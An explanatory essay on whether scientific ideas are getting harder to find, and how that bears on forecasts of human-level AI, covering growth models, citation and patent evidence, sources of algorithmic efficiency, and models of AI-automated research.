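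Charles Jones, who proposed the growth equation discussed earlier, combined the two approaches. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, assumes that each combination's quality is a random draw, as in Kortum's model, but from a thin-tailed distribution. He also allows combinations of any number of ingredients. Since a recipe can either include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. With a standard thin tail, the best of them improves with the logarithm of that number:

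| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Chance that one more recipe is a record | Approximate quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 14 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 28 |

In the model, each additional recipe becomes extremely unlikely to beat the best one so far. But doubling the number of ingredients still doubles the quality of the best recipe, because the number of possible recipes grows fast enough to offset the falling odds. Technology therefore grows exponentially as long as the number of ingredients researchers explore does, which requires a growing number of researchers.

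The weak point is testing, because nobody can try a trillion recipes. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance (the economist George Akerlof's example was chicken ice cream), much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that if every combination cost real money to examine, growth in the model would slow. It also describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which researchers lose their ability to sort through the possibilities as these multiply. Progress in that model also slows but never stops.

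Kortum's model implies a constant number of valuable new ideas per year even as research grows, while Jones's implies an exponentially rising number of ever smaller improvements. Kortum found that the annual number of patents was stable, but it has since risen sharply, and US inventors received 186,000 in 2019. Jones also notes that the annual number of breakthrough patents, as Kelly and colleagues measure them, rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, and that patenting grew between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes.

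These figures favour Jones's model, but not decisively. He acknowledges that changes in the law may have altered what counts as a patent. The number of breakthrough patents partly reflects how much people patent, and that number was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980, when research was expanding. Jones also cites the growth in academic publications, but publishing a paper doesn't require improving on the best existing idea.

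His model has a further consequence for big insights. Suppose 1,000 technologies each improve by 2 per cent a year, and each new record adds one unit of quality on average. The thin tail then gives these numbers:

| Year | Quality of the best technique | Improvements per year | Improvements of at least 10% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 74 |
| 80 | 50 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 115 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.1 |

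Growth never slows, but large steps almost disappear. If "big insights" means improvements above a fixed percentage, then they do run out, but that doesn't mean technology is about to stagnate.

### Crowded fields

Research can also slow down because of how scientists divide their attention. Chu and Evans (2021) found that citations in large fields concentrate on established papers. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) summarises their study as finding that progress per person was slower in fields with more researchers, even among equally mature fields.

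Nunn and colleagues show how crowding could have this effect without any shortage of ideas. In their model, researchers at the frontier take steps forward and everyone else spends their time catching up. The larger the community, the faster the frontier moves and the more often people fall behind. If everyone knows who is furthest ahead, then

speed of progress ≈ √(2*N* ÷ π)

where *N* is the number of researchers. A community of 100 takes about 8 steps in the time each member takes to do one thing, and a community of 10,000 takes about 80. Progress per researcher falls by 90 per cent, although each step is as easy as ever.

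By the same formula, the 23-fold increase in US research effort since the 1930s would have reduced progress per researcher by a factor of 4.8, compared with the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues estimated. The effect could be much larger if researchers can't tell who is ahead, because the speed of progress then has a ceiling and additional researchers eventually contribute almost nothing. The model is too abstract to show which version is closer to reality, but in the model crowding could explain anything from a small part of the decline to more than half.

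Chu and Evans's result could reflect fishing out as well as crowding. When two fields began in the same year, researchers in the larger one have usually done more research in total. In Kortum's terms, they have made more draws, so fishing out would also reduce the field's progress per researcher. Isolating crowding would require comparing fields with the same amount of past research but different numbers of current researchers.

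### Do breakthroughs exhaust their own fields?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that a successful idea can use up the variety its successor would need. They studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, a period that includes the transformer, large language models and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made deep learning popular.

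Attention did narrow after the transformer appeared in 2017. Lu and colleagues measured how unevenly papers' main keywords were distributed, on a scale where 0 means all are equally common and values near 1 mean a few dominate. The figure had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 per cent over the same period.

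To measure exhaustion, the researchers treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun qualifies in a year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten do the next. It counts as dead after three years without qualifying. The number of living nouns rose after each breakthrough and then fell below the ceiling predicted by a fitted curve. The drop was modest after AlexNet and steep after the transformer.

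New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words before 2017, so the transformer's central idea might not count as new. A dataset's name, however, would count if enough papers mentioned it. Lu and colleagues found similar patterns with noun phrases, which capture some new combinations of old words but also include names. The ten-paper threshold is also a problem, because more nouns pass it when more papers come out.

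The curves are also less informative than they look. Each has six adjustable parameters, but there are only about six yearly observations from AlexNet to the transformer, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. One parameter sets how far the final years fall below the ordinary growth curve, and the model cannot place them above it.

The evidence since 2022 is even weaker. Lu and colleagues' data end in December 2025, so they can't score 2025, which requires knowing which nouns appear in 2026. The score for 2024 depends on papers from 2025, some of which the database had probably not yet added. Lu and colleagues concede that they have too little data from this period to make a definitive claim about the newest cycle.

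The timing of the breakthroughs doesn't support their argument either. If narrower attention after 2017 had depleted the field, the next breakthrough should have taken longer. They identify that breakthrough as large language models and date it to about 2022, five years after the transformer. The transformer had also come five years after AlexNet.

They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, became precise enough to nearly show individual atoms. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, produced a smaller wave of new nouns but revived many old ones, as biologists returned to proteins whose structures earlier methods couldn't determine. So a topic can look exhausted when researchers only lack the right tool.

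### Older scientists and narrower careers

Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that scientists' work tends to become less disruptive but more novel as they age. If so, an ageing workforce would lower average disruptiveness even with no shortage of ideas. The finding shares the weaknesses of the CD index described earlier. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined it with separate measures of how papers start, extend and generalise lines of research, and called for re-evaluating earlier evidence on what makes scientists innovative.

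Age may matter less than staying in one field. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish:

number of fields ∝ (number of papers)^*β*

Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a *β* of 0.72, so the number of his fields grew by about 65 per cent each time his number of papers doubled. For a particle physicist with a *β* of 0.23, the number of fields grew by only about 17 per cent with each doubling.

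Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with age in every group. But the quarter with the highest *β* were about as likely to write one late in their careers as the quarter with the lowest were early on. Depletion across science can't easily explain such a large difference between people working at the same time. However, newcomers to a field may cite unusual sources that their new colleagues then ignore, which would raise their disruption scores even if their ideas were no more original.

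Scientists who move between fields also publish fewer papers a year, so a university that hires and promotes by number of publications will tend to select against them. Their share of new scientists has declined in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. The burden of knowledge could cause the same decline, since changing fields is harder when there is more to learn.

### Telling the explanations apart

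All of these explanations predict that a new field will be productive at first. It has untouched ideas, little to learn, few competitors and often young researchers. The early success of new fields therefore can't show which explanation is right. Other changes are more revealing:

| Explanation | A powerful new instrument arrives | Half the researchers leave a field | Funders or universities change their rules |
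|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing out | Large gain, until the new finds run low | Discoveries remain hard | Little change |
| Burden of knowledge | Small gain, unless old knowledge becomes unnecessary | Discoveries remain hard | Some gain from faster training |
| Crowding | Small gain | Progress per researcher recovers | Gain if attention spreads out |
| Ageing and poor incentives | Small gain | Depends on who leaves | Large gain |

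The evidence on instruments supports fishing out, provided that the pool can refill. Better telescopes let astronomers keep finding asteroids, even though the average asteroid they found was smaller. Microscopists had been developing cryo-electron microscopy since the 1970s, but new ideas in structural biology surged only when better detectors arrived, and were already declining by late 2015. We would expect this rise and fall if a new instrument opens up a new stock of ideas that researchers then use up, although the evidence for it relies on Lu and colleagues' count of nouns.

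Kortum came close to testing crowding against depletion in a study he describes in his 1994 paper. He found that patenting rose with current research and fell with the amount of research already done. Fishing out and the burden of knowledge would each explain the effect of past research, but crowding alone would not. The result may not hold for later decades, since Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research rose after 1977.

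Institutions matter too. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after a leading life scientist died prematurely, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. The death didn't change the biology, so the opportunities for this work must have existed already.

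Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso also compared biomedical researchers under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for years and tolerates early failure, while standard US government grants fund specific projects for shorter periods. The institute's researchers produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with government grants, and were more likely to explore new directions. The institute picks its researchers carefully, so some of the difference may come from talent that the comparison did not control for.

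Both studies compare scientists who worked in the same era. They are good evidence that institutions hold back some discoveries, but they don't show whether institutions hold back more now than in the 1930s. Institutions would have to hold back many more now to explain the fall in research productivity since then.

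## Counting the insights still needed for human-level AI

AI research may suffer from fishing out, crowding and a growing burden of knowledge as much as any other field. But the date of human-level AI also depends on how many big insights it still requires. The simplest calculation is

years to wait = big insights still missing ÷ big insights found per year

People who expect a long wait for human-level AI think that many insights are still needed and that the rate of discovery is flat or falling. Even if ideas have become harder to find, as the evidence suggests, discovery slows only if the research workforce grows too slowly to make up for it.

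### Why the share already found matters most

Suppose researchers have found 100 of the big insights that human-level AI requires, and find another 1.5 a year. If those 100 are 90 per cent of the total, the remaining 11 will take about 7 years to find. If they are half, the remaining 100 will take about 67 years.

If the rate of discovery starts at 1.5 insights a year and falls by 2 per cent annually, researchers will find only 75 more insights (1.5 ÷ 0.02), however long they search.

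| Share already found | Insights missing | Wait if the rate rises 2% a year | Wait if the rate is flat | Wait if the rate falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 7 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| 75% | 33 | 18 years | 22 years | 29 years |
| 60% | 67 | 32 years | 44 years | 110 years |
| 50% | 100 | 42 years | 67 years | Endless |
| 10% | 900 | 128 years | 600 years | Endless |

If researchers have already found 90 per cent of the insights needed for human-level AI, it hardly matters whether discovery is speeding up or slowing down. But if they have found less than 57 per cent (100 ÷ 175), a steady 2 per cent decline means they will never find the rest. The trend is therefore of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know the share already found. Historians can list the insights behind today's AI, but nobody can say what fraction of the total these are until someone has built human-level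 AI.

The calculation also assumes that all insights are interchangeable and that human-level AI requires every one. If several designs would work, researchers need only the insights for one of them.

### The Median Group's model

The Median Group, a small research organisation, turned this calculation into an interactive model in 2018 and later revised it. Its members listed major technical insights in the history of AI, going back to China's Han dynasty. Users guess what share of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long finding the rest will take.

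Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, described the Median Group's model in a review of forecasts. The model counted only insights at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 neural network design for processing sequences such as sentences. The Median Group fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945, in effect assuming that they will keep arriving at a constant rate.

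Users can choose a Pareto distribution, the heavy-tailed formula described earlier for the importance of discoveries, instead of guessing a single share. By Epoch AI's reading, the model then gives a 4 per cent chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100. The median date is after the year 3000.

A constant rate of discovery doesn't explain such a late date by itself. Suppose that people had found 100 insights by 2018, that they find 1.5 more a year, and that

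chance that human-level AI requires more than *x* insights = (100 ÷ *x*)^*α*

These numbers are invented, but an *α* of 0.2 comes close to Epoch AI's figures:

| *α* | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 8% | 15% | About 4085 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 18% | 33% | About 2218 |
| 1 | 15% | 32% | 55% | About 2085 |

All three rows use the same list of insights and the same rate of discovery. The median moves by 2,000 years because an *α* of 0.2 implies a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI requires more than 3,200 insights, of which people have found 3 per cent. There is no evidence for or against the 3,200 figure in the history of AI.

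Epoch AI's staff rated five models by how likely each one's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and gave the insight-based model a weight of 0.03 out of 1. At least two staff members gave it zero. The top-rated model, with a weight of 0.50, estimated when developers could afford as much computation as nature needed to produce human intelligence, and its median date was 2052. Epoch AI also noted that the straight line is too optimistic if researchers have been making the easiest discoveries first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery.

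Human-level AI has not arrived, so the model's estimate of a 4 per cent chance by 2030 has not been proved wrong. But AI has improved enormously since 2018 with few new insights of the kind the Median Group counted. The transformer dates from 2017, and since then developers have mostly trained larger versions of it with more computing power and better data. The Median Group deliberately separated insights from computing power because it thought more power alone would not keep AI advancing, so its count missed the main source of progress in the years that followed.

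### Low-hanging fruit and Hilbert's bad guesses

Luke Muehlhauser considered the depletion argument in a 2013 article for MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. Citing Arbesman's work on discoveries that become harder to make, he warned that new progress in AI might take far more effort than earlier progress. But he listed this as one of eight developments that could disrupt a forecast. Three others, such as the end of Moore's law, would also delay AI, while the remaining four, such as a breakthrough in neuroscience, could bring it forward.

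Muehlhauser gave natural language processing as his example of a part of AI where progress had clearly become harder. Four years later, researchers working on machine translation published the transformer, and language became the area in which AI advanced fastest. They may have had to work harder than their predecessors, but the difficulty Muehlhauser described predicted poorly what they would find.

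Muehlhauser also doubted that anyone can predict when an insight will come. In the early 1920s, by one account, the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2^√2 is transcendental. His order turned out to be backwards. The proof about √2^√2 came within a few years, Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013. Hilbert was at least judging well-defined problems, whereas forecasters of human-level AI have no agreed list of problems to solve.

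Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be 70 per cent confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. The Median Group's model put about 85 per cent of the probability after 2100, so it was overconfident by the second standard.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the size of the steps

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, have long disagreed about how lumpy AI progress will be. Yudkowsky thinks a few large insights could put one project far ahead of the others. Hanson expects AI to improve through many small innovations, as most technologies have. Their dispute is mainly about whether a single AI system could take over, but it also affects how we should forecast when human-level AI will arrive.

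Hanson explained the connection in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. If human-level AI requires one large insight and the average wait is 200 years, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year. If it requires many small steps, lucky and unlucky ones average out, and the total wait will probably be within about 10 per cent of 200 years. The next table assumes that researchers take the steps one after another and that each has a constant chance of success per year.

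| Steps left | Average wait | Typical deviation | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 200 years | 10% | 39% |
| 4 | 200 years | 100 years | 0.1% | 14% |
| 100 | 200 years | 20 years | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Someone who believes human-level AI needs one more great insight should therefore take seriously the possibility that it arrives early, even if the average wait is very long. A confident prediction of a distant date makes more sense for someone who expects many small steps and knows roughly how many are left.

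Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness. DeepMind's 2017 program learned the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed the programs that had used them. Hanson replied in a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias that one big advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change estimates for earthquakes in general. Two in a row would be stronger evidence.

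He then proposed testing whether AI progress is unusually lumpy by checking whether a few AI papers collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected recent machine learning to resemble other fields, because a study in *Science* had found that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines once they are divided by the discipline's average. In the 2019 interview he treated this as settled and said that citation lumpiness doesn't vary by field.

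But Hanson had already identified the test's main weakness in a note he added to his post. Citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. Suppose the best paper of the year always gets 400 citations and the runner-up 200. Those counts would be the same whether the best paper made AI systems twice as efficient or a hundred times as efficient. Hanson thought this unlikely and asked for evidence that fields differ. Without such evidence, a measure that comes out the same for nearly every discipline can't show that AI is ordinary. He suggested comparing the value of patents across fields, which might be more informative.

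A reader of the post raised a different problem, that research can advance in small steps and still produce its results all at once. The first nuclear bomb also depended on many small improvements, and none of them produced any explosive yield until the complete device produced 22 kilotons.

Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He relied on people with long experience in AI research to estimate how much work remained, and he said they uniformly thought "We're not close". He would have been very surprised to hear one of them say that one more advance would be enough. By 2026, Demis Hassabis, who has led DeepMind since co-founding it in 2010, was saying something very close to that.

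### What made language models more efficient

Researchers can also look for lumpiness by measuring how much each new method actually helped. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and his co-authors estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which innovations were responsible. They used this measure:

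efficiency gain = computation needed with the old method ÷ computation needed with the new one

They first removed recent improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time. Most had improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains since the LSTM multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements produced a factor of only 7.9 because their effects overlapped.

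The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. At one level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation, and at a higher level 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger models of 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
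| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes considered | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

By these estimates, two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The later change came in 2022, when DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came in rare large jumps, with long periods of small refinements in between.

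This looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's, but the largest numbers are extrapolations. Ho, the 2024 study's first author, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that these numbers extend the results of small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals depend heavily on the measured trend for LSTMs, which nobody has tuned as carefully as transformers. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, so it may be missing other improvements, and it leaves out the reasoning models that appeared after 2023.

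Better training data is one likely omission. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that computing power doesn't explain, since much of it comes from data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* for the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took one published model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

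The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Patel and Han's oldest design is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' table. Together, the results point to one very large advance around 2017, followed by many smaller ones, a good share of them in data. Patel and Han caution that careful data filtering probably helps small models more than large ones. They also argue that newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small-scale efficiency measurements miss.

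In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of ten or so. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving. His rough breakdown is

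600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data)

Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and isn't an expert on training these models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has far more experience and describes faster progress. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x, and guesses that the total is about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate counts some hardware improvements twice.

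The threshold problem also applies here, because the count depends on how large a gain must be to qualify as an insight. It takes about 13 successive 1.2-fold gains to equal one tenfold gain. Two forecasters who agree completely about the work ahead could therefore give different counts, with one saying that AI needs three more insights and the other saying forty.

### Computing power makes some insights easier to find

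The formula at the start of this section treats the rate of discovery as independent of everything else in AI. But if a method's advantage grows with scale, researchers with little computing power may not notice it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares this to a series of pools of ideas, each of which opens only when researchers have enough computing power to test its contents. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, so someone would soon notice the advantage.

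This weakens the case for depletion in AI, at least while computing power keeps growing. Researchers may exhaust the ideas that work at one scale and then find new ones at the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they knew their computing power would keep growing. If so, they might have found other kinds of improvement if growth had stopped.

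The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips, offers a partial test. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek evidently made up for a shortage of computing power with better methods, but the most important of those methods work best at large scale.

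Gundlach and colleagues warn that if growth in computing power slows, improvement in methods could slow with it. The stock of web text is limited too. Most of the text collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed archive more carefully. In both cases, AI progress would slow for lack of chips or text, even if plenty of insights remained.

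### Does a missing paradigm mean a long wait?

Many sceptics argue that large language models can't lead to human-level AI and that researchers need a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts this for the sake of argument and denies that it implies a long wait. He lists these landmarks on the way to today's models:

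- 1950s: neural networks.
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers.
- 2010: modern deep learning.
- 2017: the transformer and large language models.
- 2022: chatbots, with training based on human ratings of their answers.
- 2024: models that reason step by step before they answer.

To estimate the wait for the next paradigm, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the latest paradigm of a given size is *T* years old, then

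chance of a new one within *t* years = *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the chance is 50 per cent within 16 years and 25 per cent within a little over five. People who think language models are enough often expect human-level AI in three to five years, so Alexander argues that sceptics of that view should take those dates seriously too.

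The same formula produced the last row of the Pareto table, with *T* set to 67 years. Alexander gets a shorter wait because he counts from the latest paradigm instead of asking how many insights remain. His method doesn't depend on the unknown share, but it assumes that one new paradigm will be enough. If human-level AI requires three advances as large as the transformer, and they come nine years apart, the wait is 27 years.

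His own list also has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. Someone applying Lindy's law in 1977 would have given a 23 per cent chance of waiting at least another 33 years, which was the actual wait. The rule therefore allows for long gaps, but a few dates from one field aren't enough evidence that its odds are right.

Alexander also considers the objection that the next paradigm will be harder to find than the last. He replies that fields usually add researchers as they mature, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has added them at an unprecedented pace. His first point matches much of the evidence from other sciences, where the rate of discovery has held up better than research productivity. He expects a new paradigm to take effect faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up their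 computing power, which they now have.

His final argument is more speculative. AI companies have little reason to try new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stops, he expects them to go through the proposals they already have and, within months, find one that works. That might happen, but the argument assumes that a suitable proposal already exists, and someone who thinks big insights are scarce would deny that.

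### What researchers think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known researcher who thinks language models are the wrong path. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to develop "world models" at his own company, AMI. He said in a September 2026 lecture in Paris that language models are not a viable route to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). His alternative, JEPA, builds an internal representation of its surroundings and tries to predict how they will change, whereas a language model predicts the next word.

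His main evidence is that AI handles language much better than the physical world. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. The driving example is good evidence that people learn some skills from far less data, but it doesn't show how many insights it would take to close the gap.

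Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored the 2012 AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, also expects research to become more important again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026.

Some forecasters expect progress to continue without another large breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues note that many forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, assume that training efficiency will keep improving smoothly. Alexander says that language models still seem to improve with more computing power, and that the best forecast is that this will continue. So far, extending the trend has predicted progress better than the sceptics have, but that doesn't establish that the missing abilities will come in the same way.

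Hassabis's view falls between those of the two camps. In Kantrowitz's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he said in January that AI would probably need "one or two more big breakthroughs" to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence), though he allowed that scaling up existing ideas might be enough. He named continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), better memory and long-term planning. Unlike LeCun, he is sure that large models like today's will be a key part of the final system.

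In April, Demis Hassabis still thought several major advances were missing and said that scaling brought somewhat smaller gains than it once had, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Yet he saw a very good chance of AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within five years. By October he had shortened this to two or three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

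Two breakthroughs in three years would be very fast if each had to be as important as the transformer. That pace would be much less surprising if they were more like the advances of 2022 and 2024, which came two years apart and built on language models instead of replacing them.

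## When AI does the research: whether falling returns still slow progress

AI systems may find some of the missing breakthroughs themselves, and the history of human science is an uncertain guide to how quickly they would. Human research effort grows slowly because each new researcher needs two decades or more of education. A company that has trained one capable AI researcher can run copies on as many chips as the company can afford, and improving the model improves every copy.

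Copying AI systems that do research doesn't make ideas easier to find, but it may change how fast research effort grows, especially if each advance in AI also adds more researchers.

### When research on AI speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips.

1. They make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
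2. In the growth equation, twice as many researchers make progress 2^*λ* times as fast.
3. Ideas have meanwhile become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^(1 − *φ*).
4. The next doubling therefore comes sooner than the last one if *λ* is greater than 1 − *φ*, and later if it is smaller.

The returns to research compare these two forces:

*r* = *λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*)

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. With a *λ* of 1 and a *φ* of 0.5, *r* is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. With a *φ* of −1, it is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If the first doubling takes a year, the next four take this long:

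| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, but with an *r* of 2, the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty does. The equation then gives an infinite number of doublings within 41 months, so it must stop applying before that, when the software nears some limit on its efficiency.

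The feedback works only if the technology does the research that improves it. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of about 5 for computer chips, yet Moore's law never accelerated, because better chips did not take over the work of designing chips.

Progress can also stay fast when *r* is below 1, as long as companies keep adding chips. If the number of chips doubles every year, software efficiency eventually settles into doubling once a year when *r* is 0.5 and four times a year when *r* is 0.8. Falling returns bring progress close to a halt only if the number of chips also stops growing.

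AI could also have a higher *r* than human researchers. In the earlier example of the burden of knowledge, researchers' narrowing expertise lowered *φ* from 0.5 to −0.5. AI researchers that could master a whole field, however deep it became, would keep *φ* at 0.5. With a *λ* of 1, their *r* would be 2, compared with 0.67 for people, even though both were looking for the same ideas.

Nobody knows whether the true value is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If *λ* is 1, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last with a value of 0.4, and 0.6 times as long with a value of 3.6. The range is wide partly because AI companies were buying far more computing power while their software improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from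 researchers' work.

### Growing difficulty in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, simulates this feedback in more detail. In the model, AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company. It then matches the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. After that, it improves itself without human researchers.

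The group's earlier model did not account for ideas getting harder to find. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, much as in Romer's theory of economic growth. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much early AI systems would help moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder about two years later. Together with other changes, this shifted the date from January 2027 to December 2031.

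Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress in the model also depends on whether AI's research taste improves quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity". With its middle estimates, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, roughly what the simple equation gives for an *r* of 0.8. But in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as much as in the earlier model, whose *r* was equivalent to about 2.

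The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. For instance, it estimated how fast AI's research taste would improve from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks. So the 38 per cent is better read as a summary of the forecasters' uncertainty than as a measurement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also responded to the view that AI lacks some essential insight. He found it plausible that AI lacked two abilities, learning continuously and learning from less data, but he doubted that it needed either one to greatly accelerate AI research. He expected the missing paradigms to follow soon after that acceleration. If he is right, a list of missing insights is little help in predicting how long they will take to find, because researchers will find the last ones much faster than the first.

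### What happens when some tasks are left to people

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives reasons to expect smaller gains. His model divides research into tasks, and the effect of AI depends on three quantities:

- the share of tasks that AI and other machines can do
- how productive they are at those tasks
- how much slow tasks hold back the rest, which he calls the strength of bottlenecks

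To represent how strong bottlenecks are, he often uses a harmonic mean, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values. If two equally important tasks both start at a speed of 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

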